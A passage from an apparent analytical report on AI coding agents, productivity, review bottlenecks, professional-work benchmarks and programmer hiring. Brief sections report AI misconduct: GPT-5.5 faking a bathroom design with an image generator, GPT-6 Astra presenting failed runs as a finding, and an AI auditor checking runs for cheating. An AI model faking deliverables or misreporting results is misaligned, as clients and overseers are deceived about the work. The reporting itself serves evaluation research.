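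The programmers said that their job included customer meetings, team meetings, code reviews and documentation as well as coding. One, who worked on integrating and running software, put coding at 30 to 40 per cent of the job. That is about three times Kumar and colleagues' figure, but the interviewee still used it to show how little of the day went on code. The programmers saw experience and problem-solving ability as the core of the work, and survey respondents agreed that programmers must still understand what happens underneath the code.

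Much of this repeats points made by Brooks and Naur, but from personal experience. The programmer who gave the 30 to 40 per cent figure said that faults are easier to find in your own code because you remember what you were trying to do, whereas nobody has that memory of generated code. A senior programmer kept seeing bad code from juniors who relied on ChatGPT, and proposed short weekly lessons to teach them to recognise poor suggestions.

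These answers are good evidence of what programmers value but weak evidence of which work they will keep. People asked to defend their profession against a machine have a reason to name whatever the machine does badly. The researchers found that experience with AI led people to clarify and revalue the core of their profession, so their definition of that core can change as the tools improve. The interviewees already used ChatGPT to simplify problems and compare possible solutions, which is closer to design than to typing. The interviews took place before coding agents reached the mass market, and one programmer compared using ChatGPT to a faster Google search.

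## Whether faster coding produces more software

Companies' own records are better evidence of whether faster coding gets more software finished than surveys, which show where programmers' time goes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work at about 700 firms from the first lines of code to the finished feature. Coding agents raised the amount of code by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on how it is counted, but the firms did not finish significantly more work.

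### Code and finished work at 700 firms

The records come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks what engineering teams do. They cover about 300 million events, such as saved code, meetings and completed tasks, between January 2021 and March 2026. They also include firms' use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

Firms adopted these tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, comparing firms that already had the tools with firms that adopted them later or never. They find it plausible that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the tools, because security checks, legal approval and small trials take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons mostly unrelated to growth. The estimates would be too high if firms tended to buy agents just before a busy period.

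The researchers counted code in lines, commits (sets of changes that a programmer saves together) and pull requests (larger batches submitted for review). They measured finished work in issues and epics from Jira, a program for tracking tasks. An issue is one piece of work, such as fixing a fault, and closes once the new code is in use. An epic is a whole project or feature.

| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
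|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished issues and epics | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant); more than 12% ruled out |

The 12 per cent figure is an upper bound on the rise in finished work, so the actual rise could be 10 per cent or zero. Even a 12 per cent rise would be 40 per cent of the increase in lines of code and about half the increase in pull requests.

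Firms do not seem to have taken on bigger issues, which would have meant that the same number of issues contained more work. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average. Some of the extra code may have been waiting for review or never used, and some may have gone into work that nobody recorded in Jira. Programs may also have become wordier. Jellyfish reports that pull requests written with AI contain 18 per cent more code on average, although that would not explain why there were more pull requests.

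Employment did not measurably change either. Chen and Stratton can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles, after firms adopted agents. For engineers alone, they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so their estimate is consistent with a firm of 100 engineers losing 13 of them. The tighter limit on total staff doesn't exclude such a loss, because if engineers make up a fifth of a firm's employees, losing 13 per cent of them cuts the total by only 2.6 per cent. Headcounts also don't show shifts from one kind of programmer to another, which Raymond and Dillon consider.

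### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In their model, AI can cause a bottleneck by changing the quality of the code as well as the amount. For example, a team with 20 hours a week for reviews can review 40 changes at 30 minutes each. If unfamiliar code takes 40 minutes to review, the team can review only 30, even if no one submits more changes than before.

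OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, is an extreme case. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in February 2026, in *The Final Bottleneck*, that the project had more than 2,500 open pull requests. A backlog of that size builds up in a little over eight months if 50 changes arrive each day and reviewers handle 40. The program keeps changing while pull requests wait, so many of them no longer fit it, and their contributors may have lost interest in updating them.

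Ronacher recommends limiting submissions. Pi, another open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from untrusted contributors. OpenClaw is more exposed than most companies because anyone can send it code. Ronacher also does not count how many of the 2,500 came from AI. But he sees similar queues forming inside companies that have adopted AI heavily.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged into the shared program. The company gave them a year and set no limit on spending for AI tools, and they reached the target in ten months. The company's total volume of pull requests tripled, because it also had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's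 load doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. By April 2026, AI use accounted for a gain of about 50 per cent per developer. The rest of the doubling affected all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it.

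Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a merge than others of the same size by the same person in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, whereas Chen and Stratton found more revision across the firms they studied. One possible reason for the difference is that this company's reviewers had become less demanding, since humans now approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

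Two other sources give evidence on how common the bottleneck is. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests and completed 21 per cent more tasks, but their reviews took 91 per cent longer. These teams may also have differed from the others in ways besides their AI use. On public GitHub projects, by contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's but more often get no review, so a shorter queue can mean that people have stopped reading the code.

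### From code to users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* measures how the gains from AI coding tools shrink between writing code and releasing it, for individual developers on GitHub. Line completion raised the number of lines they changed by 228 per cent, commits by 36 per cent and releases (finished versions that people can install) by 10 per cent. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines changed by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

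These gains are much larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because they cover people who chose to use the tools, while Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that adopted them. People also tend to pick up a new tool when they are about to be busy. In the GitHub study, Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at developers who adopted Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Their commits rose by 23 per cent, compared with 109 per cent for those who adopted agents, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the gain.

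The researchers fitted a formula to the losses from line completion. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, output at the next stage grows by

`G = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)`

Doubling the output of one stage raises output at the next stage by 43 per cent, at the one after by 25 per cent and at the third by 17 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59 per cent, because people's effort there has not grown. But agents increased files, commits and pull requests by well more than the formula predicted, which suggests that they also help with work after the first draft of the code. If so, the bottleneck is moving towards the later stages.

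Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Many small apps have one author and need no review by colleagues, so this boom fits the view that output rises most where AI can finish a product without handoffs. But the new apps did not attract more use in total, at least in their first three months. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may be harder to find among so many. These figures also exclude the internal systems that many programmers are paid to maintain.

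### Experiments on single tasks

Experiments can separate the effect of a tool from the enthusiasm of the people who adopt it. In the first well-known one, GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers build a small web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 55.8 per cent faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes how the result of this two-hour exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. A later trial included 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company, some of whom received Copilot. The average gain was 26 per cent, but according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), it went mainly to junior developers, and seniors who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

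METR ran the best-known test of experienced programmers in early 2025. Sixteen developers from major open-source projects listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, most an hour or two long. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. With AI, the tasks took 19 per cent longer, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards believed it had. Economists had predicted it would cut the time by 39 per cent, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

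The trial was a good measure of how the AI tools of early 2025 affected skilled people working on large projects they already understood, but it did not show that AI slows programmers in general. It also showed that programmers can be wrong about their own speed, which is a reason to be careful with surveys in which developers report how many hours they save.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (range: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4 per cent less time (range: 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these estimates.

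The trial ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided submitting any issue that "AI can finish" in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. If developers hold back most tasks of this kind, the trial measures only the tasks on which AI helps least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI less attractive. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, could not easily say how long a task had taken.

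The first trial had the same problem to a lesser degree. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back important or daunting tasks, along with large, open-ended ones with which AI might have helped more. The problem was much worse in the second trial because agents had become more useful. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, puts the speed-up in the second trial at about 6 per cent overall. Giving more weight to the kinds of tasks and developers that were probably missing, with assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, raised the figure to 20 per cent.

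METR has also estimated time savings without an experiment. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven METR staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By that measure, the staff finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. The researcher considers these figures a loose upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. People give agents the tasks that suit agents, and they may use AI for tasks they would never have spent a week doing by hand.

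*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a newer user study of coding agents, found that the agents made people more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. If this also happens at work, it could explain part of the review bottleneck. A programmer who doesn't fully understand a change can't explain it well, so the reviewer has to work out more of it alone.

### Reorganising the work

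People who expect larger gains can answer that firms bought agents before changing how they work. Gains from earlier technology also took time. Companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only where they also reorganised jobs and trained people.

Evidence from the company with the doubling target partly supports this reply. By one estimate, its developers submitted about 12 per cent more pull requests when they started using AI, and most of the eventual gain came with further use. A study that follows firms for only a few months after adoption would miss much of that gain. Developers in the top quarter for AI use roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, but productive people may have used AI more because they had more work to give it.

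The gain was about 44 per cent in newer parts of the company's code, but in parts begun before 2022 it was only 12 per cent and not statistically significant. Established firms have a lot of old code, so reorganising may help them less than it helps young ones. The target was set in pull requests, so even this unusually determined effort doesn't show how many more features customers received.

Firms could also have AI review the code. This was still uncommon in mid-2025, when Jellyfish looked at 400 companies. Among those that used AI reviewers, the average company used them in only 22 per cent of its reviews. The company that He and colleagues studied relied on AI review much more, and it did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards. This is encouraging, but counting undone changes would not reveal a design that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

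Automated review can also leave people with more to do. Jellyfish tried an AI reviewer called Bugbot on its own code. Developers who used it submitted about twice as many pull requests, but their median pull request took 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5 hours for developers who didn't. Jellyfish thinks human reviewers had to divide their attention among the extra changes. Developers chose whether to use Bugbot, so the comparison is only suggestive.

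In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher accepts that machines should review code before people do, but argues that people must still understand the code because a machine cannot take responsibility for a mistake. He writes that this makes him the bottleneck, as he was two years earlier. A company can, however, choose to require less understanding. At the company with the target, nearly a third of pull requests went through without any human review.

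### What a count of finished issues leaves out

Faster coding might also improve software in ways that a count of issues doesn't measure. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may use the time they save for testing, more careful reviews or cleaning up old code. This work could prevent later faults without necessarily closing more issues. Chen and Stratton's check on the length of issues doesn't rule out such improvements, because two fixes can take equally long and differ greatly in quality.

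There is little direct evidence that quality has improved. Use of new apps has stayed flat, which is evidence against a large benefit to the public, but app use doesn't measure whether a bank's payment system has become more reliable. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, while a typical study used only five. It concluded that the tools can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a single answer for every setting.

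Time saved can overstate the value AI adds. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken three days by hand. That saves nearly three days, but the gain in value is much smaller if the chart was never worth three days of work.

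### Stronger agents

Chen and Stratton's records end in March 2026, so they exclude models released later. They also contain little work by agents that complete a whole task unsupervised. *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation*, a talk by Jellyfish's head of research (Arcolano, 2025), reports that such agents produced less than 0.2 per cent of merged pull requests. Platform Engineering (2026) reports that by March 2026 they accounted for up to 10 per cent at leading companies. The 12 per cent ceiling therefore applies mainly to agents that a programmer supervised.

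The evidence on whether better models produce more finished work is mixed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* shows that early Claude Code users' gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, a November 2026 paper on developers' actual work, found no extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. But after the last release, only 36 of the developers in the study still worked without AI, too few for a precise comparison.

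Anthropic, which has early access to new models, merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had at least doubled what each Anthropic researcher accomplished. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Some of the delays have moved to other stages of the work. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed the team down any more, but that checking, reviewing and securing it now did.

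Demirer expects AI to clear some of the later bottlenecks too, but he told MIT Sloan that he means steps that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Reviewing a change to a bank's payment system depends on both.

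## Whether the tools can take over judgement and context

Critics of the replacement view often use "judgement" to mean choosing the goal, judging quality and answering for the result, and they expect all three to stay with people. When a bank changes its payment system, for example, somebody decides that the change is worth making, somebody decides whether the new code is good enough, and somebody has to answer for it if customers pay twice. AI has got much further with some of these than with others. Most of the evidence is about quality, which is the easiest to test.

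### Whole projects for paying clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete projects that clients once paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, which sells AI training data and tests, published it in October 2025. The researchers bought past work, mainly from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people by the project. They kept 240 projects in 23 fields, including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each includes a brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

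An agent receives the brief and the files and must produce everything the client ordered. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would reject it, accept it, or accept it and find it better than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that a client would accept. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators could recognise acceptable work more reliably than anyone could specify it, much as Polanyi would have expected. They agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time, although agreement was easy at launch because they rejected nearly everything.

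Manus, the best agent at launch, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Clark and other early readers quoted 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. According to 新智元's Chinese article on the results, *AI打工大排行* (2026), American export controls had interrupted the run after 218 projects. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6 per cent even if it had failed all the others.

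Part of the rise came from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that agents in the first round had only an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. But the models had improved too. Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 4 per cent even though it already had more time and software than the launch models.

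Fable 5 still led the leaderboard of Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in late July, and stronger models have come out since. On a different test of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 per cent of 122 tasks. A computer can verify the outcomes of those tasks, so grading them requires less judgement from an evaluator.

A success rate of 15.8 per cent is probably too low to change how most clients buy this kind of work. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer if the result isn't good enough. The average project cost $633, so if AI is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects, trying it first saves an average of about $100 in freelancer fees. Running the agent and checking its work must cost less than that for the client to save money, and the researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project. Trying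 AI first makes more sense for a logo, because the client can check it at a glance.

Agents did no worse on projects that had taken the professional longer, and if anything did slightly better. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, success falls as tasks get longer, and many forecasts of replacement extend that trend. The Center for AI Safety says that current models finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours, but cannot transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly. The pattern is rough because it is based on a few dozen successes, but the kind of work seems to matter more than the amount, so METR's doubling time does little to help predict when AI will be able to take over a designer's commissions.

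### Rings, bathrooms and charts

Clients of illustrators and designers often want a small change that leaves everything else alone. One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a marquise stone, which is pointed at both ends, instead of the rectangular one. The order included a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone had a crude rounded shape that the Center for AI Safety considered unprofessional. A jeweller making the ring would probably notice this, though a buyer looking at a picture might not.

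Another client supplied a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Designers normally make such pictures from a 3D model so that the pictures show the room as it will be. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of the bathroom, but it had faked it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so a client who approved the picture would not have had a usable design.

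Fable 5 produced the best floor plan and model of the three AI systems. But the Center for AI Safety thought a client would reject all three Fable 5 projects it showed as examples, including this work and an animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

Clients who order several pictures also need them to match. Scale AI found inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next, in 14.8 per cent of the projects that agents failed at launch. Poor quality was much more common, at 45.6 per cent, and 35.7 per cent were incomplete. (Some projects failed for more than one reason.) The successes were often single items, such as logos, advertisements and sound effects. The separability view predicts this, but those agents used an image model from 2025, and OpenAI has released several since. The launch figures can't show whether the newer models keep a house or a comic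 character the same from picture to picture.

Following a client's style remains difficult even for recent models. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on work that Epoch's staff do regularly. They gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one. It produced a chart too cluttered to read, while a staff designer made a clean and simple one. The designer had presumably learned from similar examples how much Epoch leaves out, which is hard to put into an instruction.

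The test no longer includes a simpler charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that task in their daily work.

### Telling good work from bad

An agent that could tell whether its own work was acceptable could keep revising until it was. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge projects in the Remote Labor Index. It opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it passed about 3 per cent of earlier models' projects, as human evaluators had. It then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the human evaluators' rate, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the human evaluators' rate.

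The judge did put the models in roughly the right order. AI criticism can therefore improve a draft, as the second agent's did in July, even if it is a poor way to judge when the draft is good enough. The developer at Anthropic who had agents design web pages had the same problem, since the scores kept rising after the version the developer liked best.

Some of the judge's errors have little to do with taste. To catch the faked bathroom, it had to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shape of the room. Agents are still bad at operating such programs, but these errors should become less common as they get better at using computers.

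AI tools may take longer to learn taste. Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam, who leads AI research at the design software company Figma, told Fast Company Middle East in August 2026 that ready-made models are often unreliable judges of good design. The article also describes companies collecting experts' choices to train models. If these companies succeed, taste will be another skill that machines learn from examples, as people who expect AI to replace workers have argued.

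### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

Programmers already use automated tests to judge code, but these are also too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. Most of the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in public programs. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change.

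The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes approved would score 50 per cent. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some changes did not fix the fault or broke something else, and others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

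The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer would normally revise the change and submit it again. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, wrote noticeably better code than the model before it. OpenAI has since abandoned the benchmark because of flawed tests and because models had seen some of the answers in training (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). The exact share of rejections is therefore out of date, but the study is still good evidence that passing tests is a lower standard than satisfying a maintainer.

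Newer benchmarks apply the higher standard directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presented a test from Cognition, the maker of Devin Bots, that grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Cognition's harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0*, followed in October 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

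The requests are informal, and the agent has to infer any missing details from the code. It should reuse parts that already exist, follow the project's conventions and write tests that would catch real faults. In one kind of task, the request describes a bug in one place, but similar code nearby has the same bug, and a thorough agent fixes both.

Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 45.5 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 per cent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Solutions that fail an essential requirement score zero, and the others receive a weighted score for what they get right. A model that averages 49.1 per cent has therefore met all the essential requirements in at least 49.1 per cent of its solutions.

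This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can't grasp context. The best models now satisfy many of a maintainer's unstated wishes about half the time. But most of those wishes are evident from the code, and the projects are public. By contrast, the reason for an odd rule in a bank's payment system may exist only in one engineer's memory.

Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports a lower figure on a second benchmark, a test of senior-level programming that requires "taste" as well as correctness. The four leading models are tied at 34.7 per cent.

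Human maintainers are an imperfect standard too. In 80 per cent of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition's checks often found subtle faults in the accepted changes. In one check, an agent found a security hole in code that maintainers had accepted. An agent that is worse than a good reviewer overall can still notice things the reviewer missed.

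### Deciding what to try next

Programmers and designers also have to judge which idea is worth trying before they can see the result. The closest measurement of this judgement comes from AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or predicting people's preferences. They keep the details secret so that models can't learn the answers.

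A person or a model describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The person or model then designs the next experiment, and this repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single AI chip. Every person and model uses the same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

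Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard. If an expert needed all 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score, a researcher 2.3 times as efficient would need about 17. The figure compares computing time, not the quality of the final results. Its plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37, and models' results varied enormously from task to task. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

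TasteVal uses a fixed coding agent so that it can measure the choice of experiments separately from the skill of programming them. This design leaves out what researchers learn by writing and debugging their own code. The omission made little difference to Opus 4.8, which was about as efficient when it did the whole job itself, but experts may depend more on seeing the code.

The models had weaknesses that the overall score does not show. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Hong and colleagues saw a worse mistake at Epoch, where GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs in an experiment produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the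 models it was testing.

TasteVal offers no evidence that originality is the real difference between models and experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the research literature in a sample of 540 of the models' final submissions, or in the experts' submissions. Most of the experts and most of the better models combined known methods.

Each task also came with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' standard. The experts could always see their scores and might also have done worse without them, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. In almost every run with hidden scoring, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about what the hidden score would reward, which is roughly what a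 designer does when a client is vague.

### Deciding what to make

Even when the score is hidden, the researcher still receives a problem to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking worthwhile problems as part of research taste, but acknowledge that TasteVal doesn't measure it.

Brand and Burnham make the same objection to the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. Agents receive one complete request and deliver one result, whereas people often go back and forth with a client to agree on goals, settle requirements and get feedback. The freelancers who had done the work supplied the briefs for the Remote Labor Index, and Mazeika and colleagues asked them for anything that was missing. The order for the ring, for example, already specified a marquise stone. The researchers also excluded projects that required contact with the client.

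Tests that give complete instructions can make work look easier to automate than it is. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on 74 per cent of tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of mostly written office work. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with very high scores on such tests would change jobs rather than eliminate them. People would do less of the work by hand and more planning, delegating and checking, as programmers with coding agents already do.

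The objection is weaker for freelancers than for employees. Brand and Burnham accept that freelance projects come with less background, so a self-contained brief is fairly realistic. Even if a person still has to decide what to make, that person may be the client rather than the worker. A client who already knows what they want doesn't need to pay an illustrator to work it out.

Agents seem worse at finding the right improvement than at making it. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues compared agents with developers who had restructured large programs to make them easier to maintain. The agents could carry out a restructuring described in detail. Given only a general area to improve, GPT-5.2 scored 7.9 per cent for agreement with the developers' choices, or 15.1 per cent if it planned first. Newer models may do better, and a choice that differs from the developers' may be just as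 good.

People disagree about goals too, which makes this kind of judgement hard to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. But a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers had agreed more often than chance only after discussing their scores, which the models could not do. A reply confirmed this. Discussion with colleagues may therefore explain part of the gap between 60 and 77 per cent.

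At Epoch, Hong and colleagues found that AI could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that would work. This is partly the opposite of what critics would predict, so people's advantage over AI may lie more in carrying out ideas than in having them. The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on Epoch's tasks overall, and did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones such as coding and data analysis.

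An agent that can propose a goal doesn't thereby have the right to choose it. It could learn a café owner's tastes and budget from old emails and suggest a better website than the owner had in mind, but the owner would still decide, because it is their café. This part of judgement is likely to stay with people even if models become better at choosing goals, but it belongs to whoever pays for the work. Programmers and designers share in it only as long as clients want their help.

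### Answering for the result

None of these benchmarks tests who takes responsibility when something goes wrong. If a freelancer had sold the faked bathroom picture, the client could have refused to pay or left a bad review that lost the freelancer later work. GPT-5.5 has no income or reputation to lose, so the client would have to hold somebody else responsible, such as the person who ran it.

More honest and reliable models would make that responsibility easier to accept, and some evidence suggests that faking is avoidable. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote instructions and designed tasks to discourage cheating. They then had an AI auditor examine every run and checked its accusations themselves. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But people designed those safeguards, and a client who orders a bathroom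 is unlikely to set up an audit.

For now, taking responsibility involves a lot of work. Every output that met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements would have needed revision or been sent back if an employee had submitted it, so somebody has to find and fix each mistake. That can take much of the time the tool saved. If the share of requirements met approaches 100 per cent, the same person can approve far more work in a day. Epoch has already reached this point with simple charts.

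Narayanan and Kapoor count both testing and responsibility as software work that AI has left largely unchanged. The evidence now supports them more on responsibility than on testing, since agents already find faults that maintainers miss. A company can also accept responsibility without checking much. The firm with the doubling target merged many changes that no person had reviewed, and it would still have to answer to its customers if one of those changes failed.

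## What has happened to programmers' jobs

Raymond and Dillon found that large companies hired fewer programmers after buying an AI coding assistant. The drop was concentrated among juniors whose work was mostly coding, and the companies did not lay off noticeably more people. These findings are the best evidence so far on whether the tools themselves, and not just a weak market for programmers, are changing programmers' jobs.

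### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon followed 5,414 companies in the Americas and Europe from January 2021 to June 2025. The companies employ 45 million people, including about 38 per cent of American programmers, and all of them already stored and reviewed their code on GitHub. GitHub's records show when each one bought Copilot, and online career profiles show whom it hired and who left. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

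Simply comparing companies with and without Copilot would be misleading, because those that eventually bought it had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed sharply in 2022, before the company version went on sale in January 2023. The researchers needed a factor that led some companies to buy Copilot earlier but was unrelated to their hiring plans.

Raymond and Dillon used the dates of companies' GitHub contract reviews, as recorded in December 2022, the month before the launch. Programmers at a large company usually can't install whatever they like, because lawyers, security staff and the purchasing department have to approve new software. These people already meet to review the GitHub contract, so that is a convenient time to consider Copilot. A company with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy chance to buy Copilot eight months before one with a review in October, because of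 when each had first signed up.

Before a review, about 4 per cent of the companies without Copilot bought it each month. The share jumped in the month of the review. A year later, reviewed companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review.

This method only works if the reviews did not affect hiring in some other way, for instance by coinciding with annual budget cuts. That is unlikely, because reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews held after its launch had no effect on the hiring of accountants. Larger companies tended to have earlier reviews, but allowing for size barely changed the results.

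### How 7.6 per cent becomes 29 per cent

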